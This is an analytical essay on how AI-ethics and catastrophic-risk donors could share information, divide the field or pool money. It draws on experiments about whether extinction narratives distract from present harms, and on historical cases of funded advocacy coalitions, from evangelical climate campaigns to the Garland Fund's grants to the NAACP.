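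Both complaints assume that the two causes compete for something scarce, but whether they do depends on the resource. A dollar spent on extinction risk harms the ethics camp only if it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn would probably have spent their money on global health or other catastrophic risks, so the ethics camp lost little. The complaint is stronger at a general foundation with a fixed budget, where grants on runaway AI and biased hiring software may compete directly.

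Even when their donors are friendly, AI ethics and catastrophic-risk groups compete for legislators' time, which is scarcer than either side's money. A committee with room for one AI bill this year has to choose between regulating the most powerful models and regulating software that screens job applicants, unless somebody writes a bill that covers both.

### Testing the distraction charge

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

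Three groups read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about catastrophe, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. The first two rows use a 1-to-5 scale, and the last two use a 1-to-10 scale.

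| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

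The headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously. In the February experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distracting them from it.

The 0.42-point drop in May is the only result that supports the ethics camp's complaint. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against 0.05). The larger June experiment didn't reproduce it, and its figures imply that the true effect lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the May and June estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so if catastrophe headlines distract people at all, the effect seems small.

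For donors, the study has two weaknesses. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. More importantly, people can give both dangers a 9 on a rating scale, but a foundation that spends another million on one has a million less for the other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments in support of its title. That is a reasonable conclusion about readers, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether extinction talk shifts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

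The regressions Hoes and Gilardi discuss don't test the opposite complaint, that attention to present harms crowds out concern about catastrophe. People did rate present harms as more likely than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A campaign that follows public reactions will therefore tend to drift toward present harms, so a catastrophic-risk funder has some reason to worry about joint advertising.

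### Four proposals for a truce

Several researchers proposed ways to bridge the divide between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT made the argument much louder.

Baum called people focused on near-term AI "presentists" and people focused on long-term AI "futurists." He argued that the more important division is between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about their work's effects, design AI that is safer whatever its level of ability, and pass policies that help in both the near and long term. He expected that emphasizing near-term AI would often help, because policymakers are more interested in it.

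A catastrophic-risk donor would object to that last piece of advice, because if everybody leads with near-term AI, long-term AI may never get attention. Baum also concedes that people who agree on helping society will still disagree about which effects to work on, and a donor with one grant to make has to settle that question.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) accept that there are two camps but think each can help the other. They advise people with long-term concerns to take part in today's debates, because the policies and working relationships formed now could affect the long term. People with short-term concerns could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. The exchange looks uneven to me, since an organization fighting a biased welfare algorithm this year needs lawyers and data more than a forecast.

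*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gave stronger support to the first half of their argument. It argues that today's systems may worsen other existential risks through their social and political effects. If so, reducing some present harms is worth funding by a catastrophic-risk funder's own criteria. But the paper proposes mechanisms without estimating how large the effects are, so a donor can't use it to judge whether a grant against disinformation would do more to prevent catastrophe than funding another laboratory researcher.

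Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels themselves caused trouble, because they mix up four separate questions:

- Capabilities: does the work concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the work cover harms of every size or only very large ones?

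A biased lending system that kept a community in poverty for generations would combine present capabilities with distant impacts, so it does not fit the usual labels. Donors could describe their grants by the capabilities involved and the timing of the impacts, then look for overlaps. A civil-rights foundation and a catastrophic-risk funder might both want to know how to audit current systems, although they disagree about how much uncertainty to tolerate.

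Clearer language removes misunderstandings but not the disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that people's positions on certainty and extremity often reflect why they chose their work. A donor who refuses to fund anything speculative and a donor who cares only about extreme harms will turn down each other's proposals even if they understand each other.

The proposal most useful to donors came from Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people adopt a common policy while setting aside their reasons for it. They think it suits urgent practical problems when the underlying disagreement looks impossible to settle soon. Their examples include norms for publishing research that people could misuse, international rules on military AI, protection against AI disinformation, and limits on tools that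 manipulate citizens.

They also use history to argue that divisions are costly. In 2003 a public quarrel between two scientists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, reduced the debate on nanotechnology to a caricature, and the field missed a chance to engage politicians. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. The third case is the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Three selected cases can't show that unity caused the successes, since scientists may find it easier to unite when a policy is already within reach.

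Stix and Maas list weaknesses in their own proposal. An agreement that leaves its reasons unstated can break without warning when circumstances change, much as an alliance built on secondary beliefs can. It may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy, or settle on something vague. "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", for example, commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories agree only with its "spirit", is somewhat vague in this way, although its demand for a ban on superintelligence is specific enough.

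An ethics donor could object that these proposals come largely from the catastrophic-risk side. Baum, Prunkl and Maas all worked at institutes known for studying catastrophic or long-term risks. A truce also benefits that camp, which is the richer one, because a joint project gives catastrophic scenarios some of the ethics movement's standing with governments. A catastrophic-risk donor might reply that it would be funding causes it considers less urgent in return for political help that no one has measured. Both objections are weaker against an agreement on one policy than against a general merger of the two camps.

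### Sharing information

Donors could begin by telling each other what they plan to fund. In the earlier example of the parents' group, a $100,000 grant added only $20,000 to the work on a bill, partly because another foundation withdrew. If the catastrophic-risk funder had known that foundation's plans, the two could have agreed that the foundation would stay and the funder would add $20,000. The same amount of work would then have cost the funder $80,000 less, provided the group had left its own money in place.

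Sharing plans takes staff time and reduces donors' privacy, but it may harm grantees more. A group that made a poor impression on one donor could lose the support of three others who hear about it. Close contact can also make donors think alike, as Bartosiewicz and Miley found among the West Coast climate foundations. Donors can reduce these risks by sharing facts, such as the size and dates of planned grants, but not their opinions of applicants.

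### Dividing the field

Donors could also agree on who funds what. To some extent they already divide the work without an agreement. Humanity AI's members fund workers, schools and artists, while Coefficient Giving funds laboratories and policy experts. A formal division would require each side to give up its say over the other's share and to trust the other to keep funding it.

Some projects can fall between the two groups of donors. Suppose a union wants to hire someone to work on audits of the most powerful AI models. Humanity AI's open call invites workers to fight for standards on AI in the workplace, so an audit of a model's ability to help design a virus is a poor fit. The union doesn't fit well under Coefficient Giving's headings of technical safety, security and fieldbuilding either. Campos and Schiff name independent auditing among the concerns that the two communities may share,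 so each donor could reasonably assume that the other will pay. An agreement to divide the field will make this gap worse unless it lists such subjects and names a donor for each.

### Funding the same grantee

Packard, a member of Humanity AI, already pays for work that catastrophic-risk funders value. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists to work on reducing risks from AI. The foundation listed the first grant under special initiatives and the second, for core support, under its program on democracy, rights and governance. Conversely, the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid the law-reform charity JUSTICE through its fairness track.

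These sums are small, and the records don't show that any donors coordinated them. They do show that a foundation can fund AI safety from a democracy budget without joining the safety movement.

Such a grant can also allow a catastrophic-risk funder to give more, because many grantees limit the share of their funding they take from any one donor. The second donor's name helps when the grantee meets officials who distrust money from the AI safety movement.

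Each donor has to accept that the grantee will do some things the donor would not have paid for. For example, if AI Now took money from a catastrophic-risk funder alongside MacArthur's grant for its national security work, it might publish a paper calling extinction scenarios a distraction. A project grant for one agreed piece of work avoids part of the problem, because neither donor's money pays for the grantee's other work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges avoid the need to negotiate, since a grantee claims the money by raising more from any other donor.

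Co-funding works best when the same work serves the goals of both kinds of donor. A laboratory that tests models before release could check whether a model gives discriminatory answers or help with weapons. The two tests require different experts but the same model access, computing power and legal right to publish, so two donors could split the shared costs and each pay for its own experts.

### Pooling money

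A common fund is the most demanding option, because donors give up the final choice of grantees. Even Humanity AI's members, who agree on much more than the two camps do, have made little use of their pooled fund. By autumn 2026 it had awarded or set aside $18 million, less than 4 percent of their pledge.

Whether a pooled fund is worthwhile depends on how much the donors' interests overlap. Suppose a catastrophic-risk funder and an ethics foundation each put in $5 million. The pool spends $3 million on projects that both value and splits the remaining $7 million evenly between projects that only one of them values. Each donor then sees $6.5 million go to work it values. Without the pool, if each had spent $1 million of its $5 million on shared projects, each would have seen $6 million go to work it values, counting the other donor's $1 million. Each therefore gains $500,000 from the pool,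 before subtracting the cost of a staff and a board.

The existing pool would be a poor fit for a catastrophic-risk funder. The open call excludes research-only projects and omits security. It also gives priority to projects that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Humanity AI favors these models because communities can control them without depending on a company. Many people in AI safety fear that openly releasing the most powerful models would let anyone remove their safeguards, and Stix and Maas list open development of advanced AI among the long-term worries. Humanity AI's projects will mostly use models far too weak for this to matter, but a joint fund would need a rule on open-weight models before it took applications.

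As a compromise, donors could use separate panels like those at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with each donor's advisers choosing part of the grants, although the fairness panel there gave mostly to researchers. Two donors who wanted to try this could start with a fixed sum for one product, such as a public method for auditing AI models for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. Each could then judge whether the method worked without first agreeing on which harm is worse.

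## When an alliance looks bought

An alliance looks bought when observers believe it exists because one side pays the other. Grants leave records that opponents can find. The belief can do harm even when it is false, because a catastrophic-risk funder benefits from an ally mainly through what other people conclude from the ally's support.

### How suspicion spreads

In the earlier example, a legislator's odds that an incident-reporting bill is popular double when a parents' group endorses it. The endorsement should move her less if she hears that a donor may have paid for it, because a paid group would have backed the bill whatever voters thought. If she thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the group was paid, the endorsement multiplies her odds by only 1.47, and if she is certain, she learns nothing from it about the bill's popularity.

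Suppose five such groups sign a letter, and at first she thinks each has a 5 percent chance of having been paid by a donor. Each signature multiplies her odds by 1.85, so the five raise them from even to about 22 to 1. A reporter then finds that a donor paid one group. If she ignores that group and trusts the others as before, her odds drop to about 12 to 1. If she also begins to think each of the other four has a 25 percent chance of having been paid, her odds drop to less than 5 to 1. Suspicion of those four reduces her odds by a larger factor than ignoring the paid group does, even if none of the four took money.

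If one group in a coalition looks bought, how much to suspect the others depends on what links them, since a common donor or organizer would make their endorsements less independent. A funder that pays one member therefore risks the reputations of members it has never met.

### Experiments on hidden sponsors

The communication researcher Michael Pfau and colleagues tested campaigns by front groups, organizations whose names hide a corporate sponsor, in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (2007). The campaigns shifted opinion in the short term, but people turned against the sponsor when the researchers exposed the deception.

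Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015) that an election attack ad from an unfamiliar group worked better than the same ad from a candidate, but that information about the group's donors removed the advantage. In *Poisoning the Well* (2023), Edward Walker and Andrew Le found that news of covert sponsorship can lower people's trust in advocacy groups in general. The legislator's letter illustrates this spread of suspicion.

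Together these experiments suggest that disclosure makes a group somewhat less persuasive immediately, while concealment avoids that loss but risks a larger one later. But they mostly concern companies and election donors, so they provide little evidence about a foundation that pays a church to campaign for something the church already believes. Participants also know almost nothing else about the group, while a legislator may have dealt with it for years.

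### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

On 8 February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders, including the megachurch pastor Rick Warren and the heads of 39 Christian colleges, called for a federal law to limit carbon emissions. Environmental funders hoped such allies would bring Republican votes. Twelve days before the announcement, the Hewlett Foundation had awarded $475,000 for the initiative, according to its *National Religious Partnership for the Environment* (2006). The organizers spent the money on advertising.

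Hewlett also supported abortion-rights groups. Baptist Press reported that it had given the Planned Parenthood Federation of America $3.6 million in 2001 and $4 million in 2004. Concerned Women for America argued that Hewlett would not fund anything that contradicted its main missions. The anti-abortion group Operation Rescue demanded that the organizers return the grant, but they had already spent it. Their spokesman, Jim Jewell, replied that the signers opposed abortion too, and that money spent on climate advertisements could not pay for abortions.

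The leaders who signed were criticized for the decision to accept the money, but Jewell said they had taken no part in it. He didn't know whether anyone had looked into Hewlett's other grants.

The organizers disclosed their funding at the launch, where Jim Ball, who led the effort, named Hewlett and two other donors, according to Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* (2006). The New York Times listed the same three foundations that day, in an article reposted by Resilience as *Evangelical leaders join global warming initiative* (2006). The Acton Institute (2006), a free-market religious think tank, nevertheless complained that September that the publicity had not disclosed the initiative's connection to groups lobbying for abortion. The complaint was fair only in that the organizers had named their donors without describing the donors' other causes.

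The initiative soon lost momentum. In *God and Climate*, Lydia Bean and Steven Teles give the donor controversy no important role in that decline. In their account, leaders of the Christian right pressured signers to withdraw, and new signatures became hard to get. Most signers had little personal commitment to climate policy, and their congregations doubted the science. When the broadcaster James Dobson attacked Richard Cizik, an official of the National Association of Evangelicals who had promoted the statement, no pastor who had signed it was willing to criticize Dobson publicly.

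Bean and Teles (2015), in *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change*, add that carbon limits threatened business interests allied with evangelicals in the Republican Party. They think this is enough to explain the backlash. The Hewlett Foundation funded the project that published the report, so Bean and Teles had some reason not to dwell on the grant. But the timing supports their explanation. Dobson and 21 others wrote to the National Association of Evangelicals in January, before the launch made the grant public, and their letter was about the lack of agreement on global warming.

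The grant gave opponents an argument that lasted beyond the campaign. An article in The Aquila Report shows Mitch Hescox, who later ran the organizing group, still denying years afterwards that secular donors influenced its message.

### The Evangelical Immigration Table

Leaders of several evangelical organizations, including the National Association of Evangelicals, the Southern Baptists' policy office and the aid group World Relief, formed the Evangelical Immigration Table in 2012. They wanted immigration reform that would let many undocumented immigrants gain legal status. In the spring of 2013, as the Senate debated such a bill, the coalition ran about $250,000 worth of radio ads.

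The coalition was not a separate legal organization, and the National Immigration Forum, a secular advocacy group in Washington, handled its money. In June the conservative site Breitbart News reported that the forum had received grants from the foundations of George Soros, a billionaire many conservatives see as the left's main funder. Critics concluded that Soros was paying evangelicals to support immigration. The organizers replied that none of his money had paid for the advertisements.

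Their reply could be true even if Soros's grants helped make the advertisements possible. If the grants covered the forum's rent and salaries, the forum could spend other donors' money on evangelical radio. An accountant could show that no Soros dollar paid for the advertisements, but not what the forum would have done without his grants.

The Senate passed the bill on 27 June by 68 votes to 32, with 14 Republicans in favor. House Republican leaders never brought it to a vote, mainly because most of their members opposed it. The coalition survived the dispute, but critics kept making the charge. In 2024 the journalist Megan Basham repeated it in *Shepherds for Sale*, a book accusing evangelical leaders of serving progressive donors.

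### The Ploughshares Fund and the Iran deal

The Ploughshares Fund is a foundation that funds work to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. Several of its grantees campaigned for the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. In May 2016 the New York Times Magazine quoted Ben Rhodes, an adviser to President Obama, saying that the White House had "created an echo chamber" of outside experts. He named Ploughshares as one of the groups that had helped.

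The Associated Press then reported that the foundation had paid J Street, a liberal Jewish advocacy group, $576,500 to promote the deal and the Arms Control Association $282,500. The foundation had also given National Public Radio $100,000 in 2015, partly for coverage of Iran. Republicans in Congress, who had opposed the deal from the start, took this as proof that the administration and its allies had misled the public.

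The story probably had little effect on the deal. Senate Democrats had blocked a resolution against it in September 2015, eight months before the story. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, but as a candidate he had denounced it well before Ploughshares became an issue.

Ploughshares had published its grants, and the Arms Control Association had supported negotiated limits on nuclear weapons since the 1970s, so nobody could plausibly say that a grant had created the association's opinion. National Public Radio had more to lose because listeners expect a news organization not to take sides, though it said the money had not influenced its reporting. Rhodes probably did the advocates more damage than the grants did, because he implied that seemingly independent experts were repeating what officials had told them.

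### Humans First

In January 2026 Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risk, incorporated what became Humans First. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, NBC News reported that the center had "incubated" the group and lent it money, to be repaid from donations. Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left and a right coalition.

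The attack came from the right, in Jordan Schachtel's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier. "Astroturf" means a fake grassroots movement, and "EA" is effective altruism, a philosophy of using evidence to do the most good. Many AI safety donors have ties to it. Schachtel argued that the founders had not publicized their jobs at the center, which had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. He added that before the group rebranded, its Instagram account showed almost only staff of EA-linked organizations. Schachtel is a party to the dispute, treats AI safety as a disguise for censorship and, according to Transformer, advises the advocacy group Innovation Council Action.

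The group's chair, Amy Kremer, is a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the Trump rally that preceded the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. She told the Washington Examiner that she was "not for sale." She said that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, that he had not given to the center for several years, and that the group had separated from the center before she joined (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

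She told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, but she would not say how large it was. The group did not answer a question about other funders. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it has a stake here as well.

Humans First's main selling point was that left and right stood together, but in April, about a month after its launch, it became a purely conservative organization under Kremer. She attributed the change to how differently the left and right talk and organize. Transformer concludes that criticism of the group's origins also seems to have played a significant role. Joe Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, left. Alex McCoy, who had led the left coalition, helped turn that coalition into a separate organization and then left too.

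The new version still had access to people near the president. On 18 May more than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release, as many catastrophic-risk funders want. The signers included Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The Future of Life Institute had given the Institute for Family Studies $550,000, so an informed reader would not count the two signatures as fully independent.

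Outside Washington, the funding seems to have mattered much less. When Transformer's reporter visited a protest against a data center in New Jersey, few people there knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Some progressives, worried about Kremer's politics rather than about effective altruists, had asked an organizer whether the group supported white nationalism or attacks on women's rights.

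### OpenAI and the child-safety coalition

The other case of 2026 involved a company that wanted to influence the rules for its own product. In late 2025 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, were preparing rival California ballot measures on minors' use of chatbots. On 9 January 2026 they announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require age checks and independent safety audits. It dropped the nonprofit's proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

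EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined child-safety and civil-society groups in openly asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides or psychiatric hospitalizations of teenagers.

In March the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policies, including age verification and limits on advertising to children. The San Francisco Standard found that many of the coalition's emails did not make clear that OpenAI was paying for the effort. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that the Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, and adds that the coalition's website did not mention the company either. The French article *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge* reports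 that some leaders learned of OpenAI's role only after the coalition's public launch.

At least two groups then withdrew. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" to the Standard. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had declined to join after discovering OpenAI's involvement. He said he did not want the company "to write their own rules for how they interact with children", according to Futurism. The coalition's members and an OpenAI executive responded that they were fighting for the strongest AI child-safety law in the country.

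OpenAI's support for the policies was public. Common Sense Media (2026) had announced it in a press release, and the Wall Street Journal reported in January that the company had pledged $10 million to the campaign. But many groups did not know that OpenAI was behind the organization writing to them. A busy director of a small nonprofit can't be expected to connect a January press release with a March email sent under another name.

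Unlike most of the other critics in these cases, the people who complained wanted stricter rules for chatbots, so they were the allies the coalition needed. A catastrophic-risk funder might approach the same groups next, and after this experience those groups have good reason to ask any new AI organization who funds it.

### The charge against the whole field

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who helped shape the Trump administration's industry-friendly AI policy, accuses the whole field of AI safety, claiming that Open Philanthropy paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, according to Fortune (2025). As evidence, he cites polls in which 83 percent of people in China but 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributes the American figure to "propaganda money".

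Parts of this are true. One donor supplies most of the field's money, and the training it supports has helped people get jobs at AI labs, think tanks and the federal government, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes. Political spending has also grown. Public First Action, which favors stronger oversight of AI, had raised $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic sells AI and would have to follow the rules it is paying the group to support.

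But Sacks's poll shows only that Chinese and American opinion differ, and differences in news media, recent economic growth and much else could explain that. Seismic found that existential risk, which the donors warn about, worries Americans least. We would expect the opposite if donors had taught Americans what to fear. In a 2025 Pew survey, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, which would be an odd result for a left-wing campaign.

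Critics also inflate the sums. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claims that the effective altruism movement has spent $5.9 billion over six years, but the Washington Examiner notes that this total covers left-of-center political causes, grantmaking and lobbying. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 2025, and most of that did not pay for campaigning.

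Even Schachtel concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may have come to their doubts about AI sincerely, through their own religious and political convictions. In his words, the organizers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." An honest coalition organizer would describe finding people who already agree in much the same way.

The charge remains useful to Sacks's side because evidence against it can be taken as evidence for it. An unusually broad alliance would normally suggest that many people hold a view independently, but someone who already suspects a hidden organizer will see the breadth as proof of one. The Future of Life Institute made that suspicion easier to hold when it invited people to New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. Schachtel cites The Verge's account of that meeting as evidence of careful engineering.

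### Funding, concealment and mismatch

The five cases differ in what outsiders could know about the money and in how badly the donor fitted the people it helped.

| Case | What was known at the start | The conflict critics pointed to | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Climate Initiative | Organizers named the donors | Hewlett also funded abortion-rights groups | Recruitment stalled, mainly for other reasons |
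| Evangelical Immigration Table | Few people knew how the coalition handled its money | The National Immigration Forum had Soros grants | Coalition survived, but the charge kept returning |
| Ploughshares grantees | The foundation published its grants | A news organization took money from an advocate | Embarrassment, with the deal already in force |
| Humans First | The founders did not advertise their jobs | Effective altruists had started a populist group | Left and right coalitions separated |
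| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Many emails did not make OpenAI's role clear | A company was seeking support for rules on itself | At least two groups withdrew |

Funding alone did the least harm. J Street and the Arms Control Association took large grants to campaign for a deal they would have supported anyway, so their supporters had little to object to. Taking a catastrophic-risk funder's money would probably be awkward at worst for a union that has asked for whistleblower protection for years.

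The clearest evidence on concealment comes from OpenAI's coalition. Some groups endorsed its policies, then left after learning that OpenAI was behind it. Golin's refusal suggests they might not have joined at all if the emails had named OpenAI. If so, concealment gained the coalition a few weeks of their support, after which it lost both their support and their trust.

Disclosure does not fix a mismatch between a funder and the people a group wants to reach. The climate initiative's organizers named Hewlett on the first day, and anti-abortion groups attacked anyway because they objected to Hewlett itself. An evangelical group that took money from a donor with the same record today could expect the same reaction. Humans First had both problems. Its publicity didn't mention its founders' jobs, and many of the conservatives it wanted to reach distrust effective altruists. It's hard to say how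 much each problem contributed to the split. Kremer's explanation, that left and right couldn't work in one organization, may account for a good part of it.

Another mismatch is between leaders and the people they claim to speak for. The pastors of 2006 had signed a statement their congregations did not support, so they were easy to frighten. The New Jersey protesters, by contrast, wanted to stop a data center for their own reasons, and a story about Humans First's funding gave them no reason to give up.

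These cases probably make funded alliances look more dangerous than they are, because alliances that nobody attacked leave no scandal to study. In the first four, the loudest accusers already opposed the policy and would have looked for another objection if the money had been clean. The loss of potential allies who never join is harder to observe. A pastor who remembers 2006 may decline an AI safety grant, or a meeting, without telling anyone why.

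## What outside money does to a grantee's priorities

A grant can change a group even when nobody suspects that a donor has bought its support. In movement capture, a funder's priorities come to replace those of the movement it funds. The funder doesn't have to give orders, because a group may spend more of its time on the subjects that bring in money.

### Changes that nobody orders

Funders influence a movement by choosing which groups to pay. In the late 1960s the Ford Foundation preferred established organizations that worked in education and law, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Suppose a movement has five groups that file lawsuits and five that organize protests, each spending $100,000 a year. If a foundation gives each legal group another $100,000, lawsuits' share of the movement's spending rises from half to two-thirds, even though no group has changed its priorities.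 The Future of Life Institute's stakeholder grants could have a similar effect because they were unlikely to go to projects that dismiss the risks of powerful AI.

Staff hired with a grant bring its subject into the group. If a child-safety organization with six employees hires a seventh to work on the most powerful AI models, her colleagues will hear about those models every week. After a year, they may sincerely believe the subject matters more than they once thought. The new employee also has a personal reason to want the grant renewed.

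Reporting duties change how a grantee's staff spend their time. A director who must tell a funder how many briefings the group held will hold more of them. An organizer writing in The Forge recalls a press conference that seemed harmless but distracted from the coalition's own ideas, and calls the episode a "crash course" in how funders relate to strategy.

When a grant is up for renewal, a director may also postpone a statement that the funder would dislike. Outsiders can't see statements that a group never makes, so the evidence comes mostly from groups that spoke up and lost money. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes several such cases. Peabody Coal cut off its grant to the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, the civil-rights organization, after the branch criticized fossil-fuel interests in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. The company explained,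 "We only give money to our friends". The Young Women's Christian Association lost its Philip Morris funding after it signed a public letter criticizing tobacco marketing. Other grantees who hear these stories may keep quiet even if their own funder would tolerate criticism.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that a left-wing foundation captured the NAACP's agenda around 1930 and moved it from racial violence to school segregation.

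The NAACP had campaigned against lynching since 1916. It persuaded the House to pass an anti-lynching bill, which died in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court held that defendants can't get a fair trial in a courtroom dominated by a mob. But wealthy donors considered the NAACP too radical, and it had little money for legal work.

The American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund, opened in 1922 with Charles Garland's inheritance. He told the directors not to use promises or conditions to control the groups they supported. The Fund soon gave the NAACP $2,500, and then $865.50, for publicity supporting the anti-lynching bill. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the Fund's board, gave the directors five recommendations for what to do next, with publicity against lynching first and fairer school funding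 last.

In 1929 the Fund stopped accepting applications and decided to support only projects that its directors or their committees sponsored. Its treasurer, Morris Ernst, had complained that the directors felt little enthusiasm for the projects they were funding. That October a committee of Johnson, Ernst and Lewis Gannett proposed spending about $300,000 on a campaign for Black southerners' rights, mainly through the courts. The smallest item in the proposed budget was $10,000 for work on lynching.

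The committee then had to cut the plan to $100,000. In March 1930 Ernst scolded Walter White of the NAACP for delaying it. White answered that he found Ernst's wishes hazy but would supply whatever Ernst specified. When he sent a draft based on Ernst's suggestions, he added, "I have no pride of authorship."

The final plan proposed lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing, and included no campaign against lynching. The Fund's board approved it by six votes to five. The joint committee that oversaw the grant had three representatives from the Fund and two from the NAACP.

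The Depression then destroyed much of the Fund's wealth, and the board initially released only $10,000, for work on schools and transportation. Charles Hamilton Houston, who became the NAACP's full-time lawyer in 1934, decided that the money could support only one national campaign and chose schools. That campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation.

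Francis also read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted mentions of violence, education, labor and voting. The board discussed violence most in every year through 1931. After that, mentions of education rose sharply.

### How strong the case for capture is

The letters Francis cites are good evidence that the Fund shaped the proposal. Historians such as Mark Tushnet have attributed the education plan to the NAACP because White wrote the memo setting it out, but the letters show that White wrote it to Ernst's specifications.

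They are weaker evidence of what White wanted instead. Francis points out that in January 1930 White sent Johnson a list of NAACP activities that began with racial violence and did not mention education. But Johnson had asked him about work on Black labor, so White had little reason to mention schools.

The political scientist Steven Teles explains changes like this as organizational maintenance, in which a group adapts its work to the money available to survive. Francis accepts that this explains part of the change but objects that it ignores how little power a Black organization had with rich white donors. Both explanations attribute the change to money, but they differ over how freely the NAACP chose it.

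The NAACP also had its own interest in schools. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited its magazine, studied southern school funding in the mid-1920s, and some historians trace the later lawsuits to his work. Francis replies that Du Bois supported many causes, was losing influence in the organization and received nothing from the 1930 grant. But the Fund had paid $5,000 for his study, so the NAACP's interest in schools was not fully independent of the Fund's money either.

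Lynchings were also declining, from 57 in 1922 to 21 in 1930 by the Tuskegee Institute's count. But the NAACP's board discussed violence more than any other subject until 1931, so the gradual decline is a poor explanation for the abrupt change that followed.

The grant probably turned the NAACP's legal work toward schools, but $10,000 alone is less likely to have set the organization's priorities for twenty years. Houston made the final decision to focus on schools, and the NAACP kept seeking an anti-lynching law. Francis acknowledges that the gain for education was not entirely a loss for the older campaign against violence. Without the grant, the NAACP might have had too little money for either. The clearest harm was that the school cases took staff time from the work on violence.

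### Foundations and Black protest after 1950

In a 1986 study of a later period, the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert combined newspaper reports of Black protest with funding records. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, they found that protest grew before outside money arrived, so foundations did not start the movement.

Most of the money went to moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and funding declined after 1973, when protest had already subsided. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that funding "channeled" organizations in a more moderate direction, toward work that paid professionals could do. But some funders supported groups they knew to be militant, apparently without trying to make them more moderate, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from its Black Power agenda.

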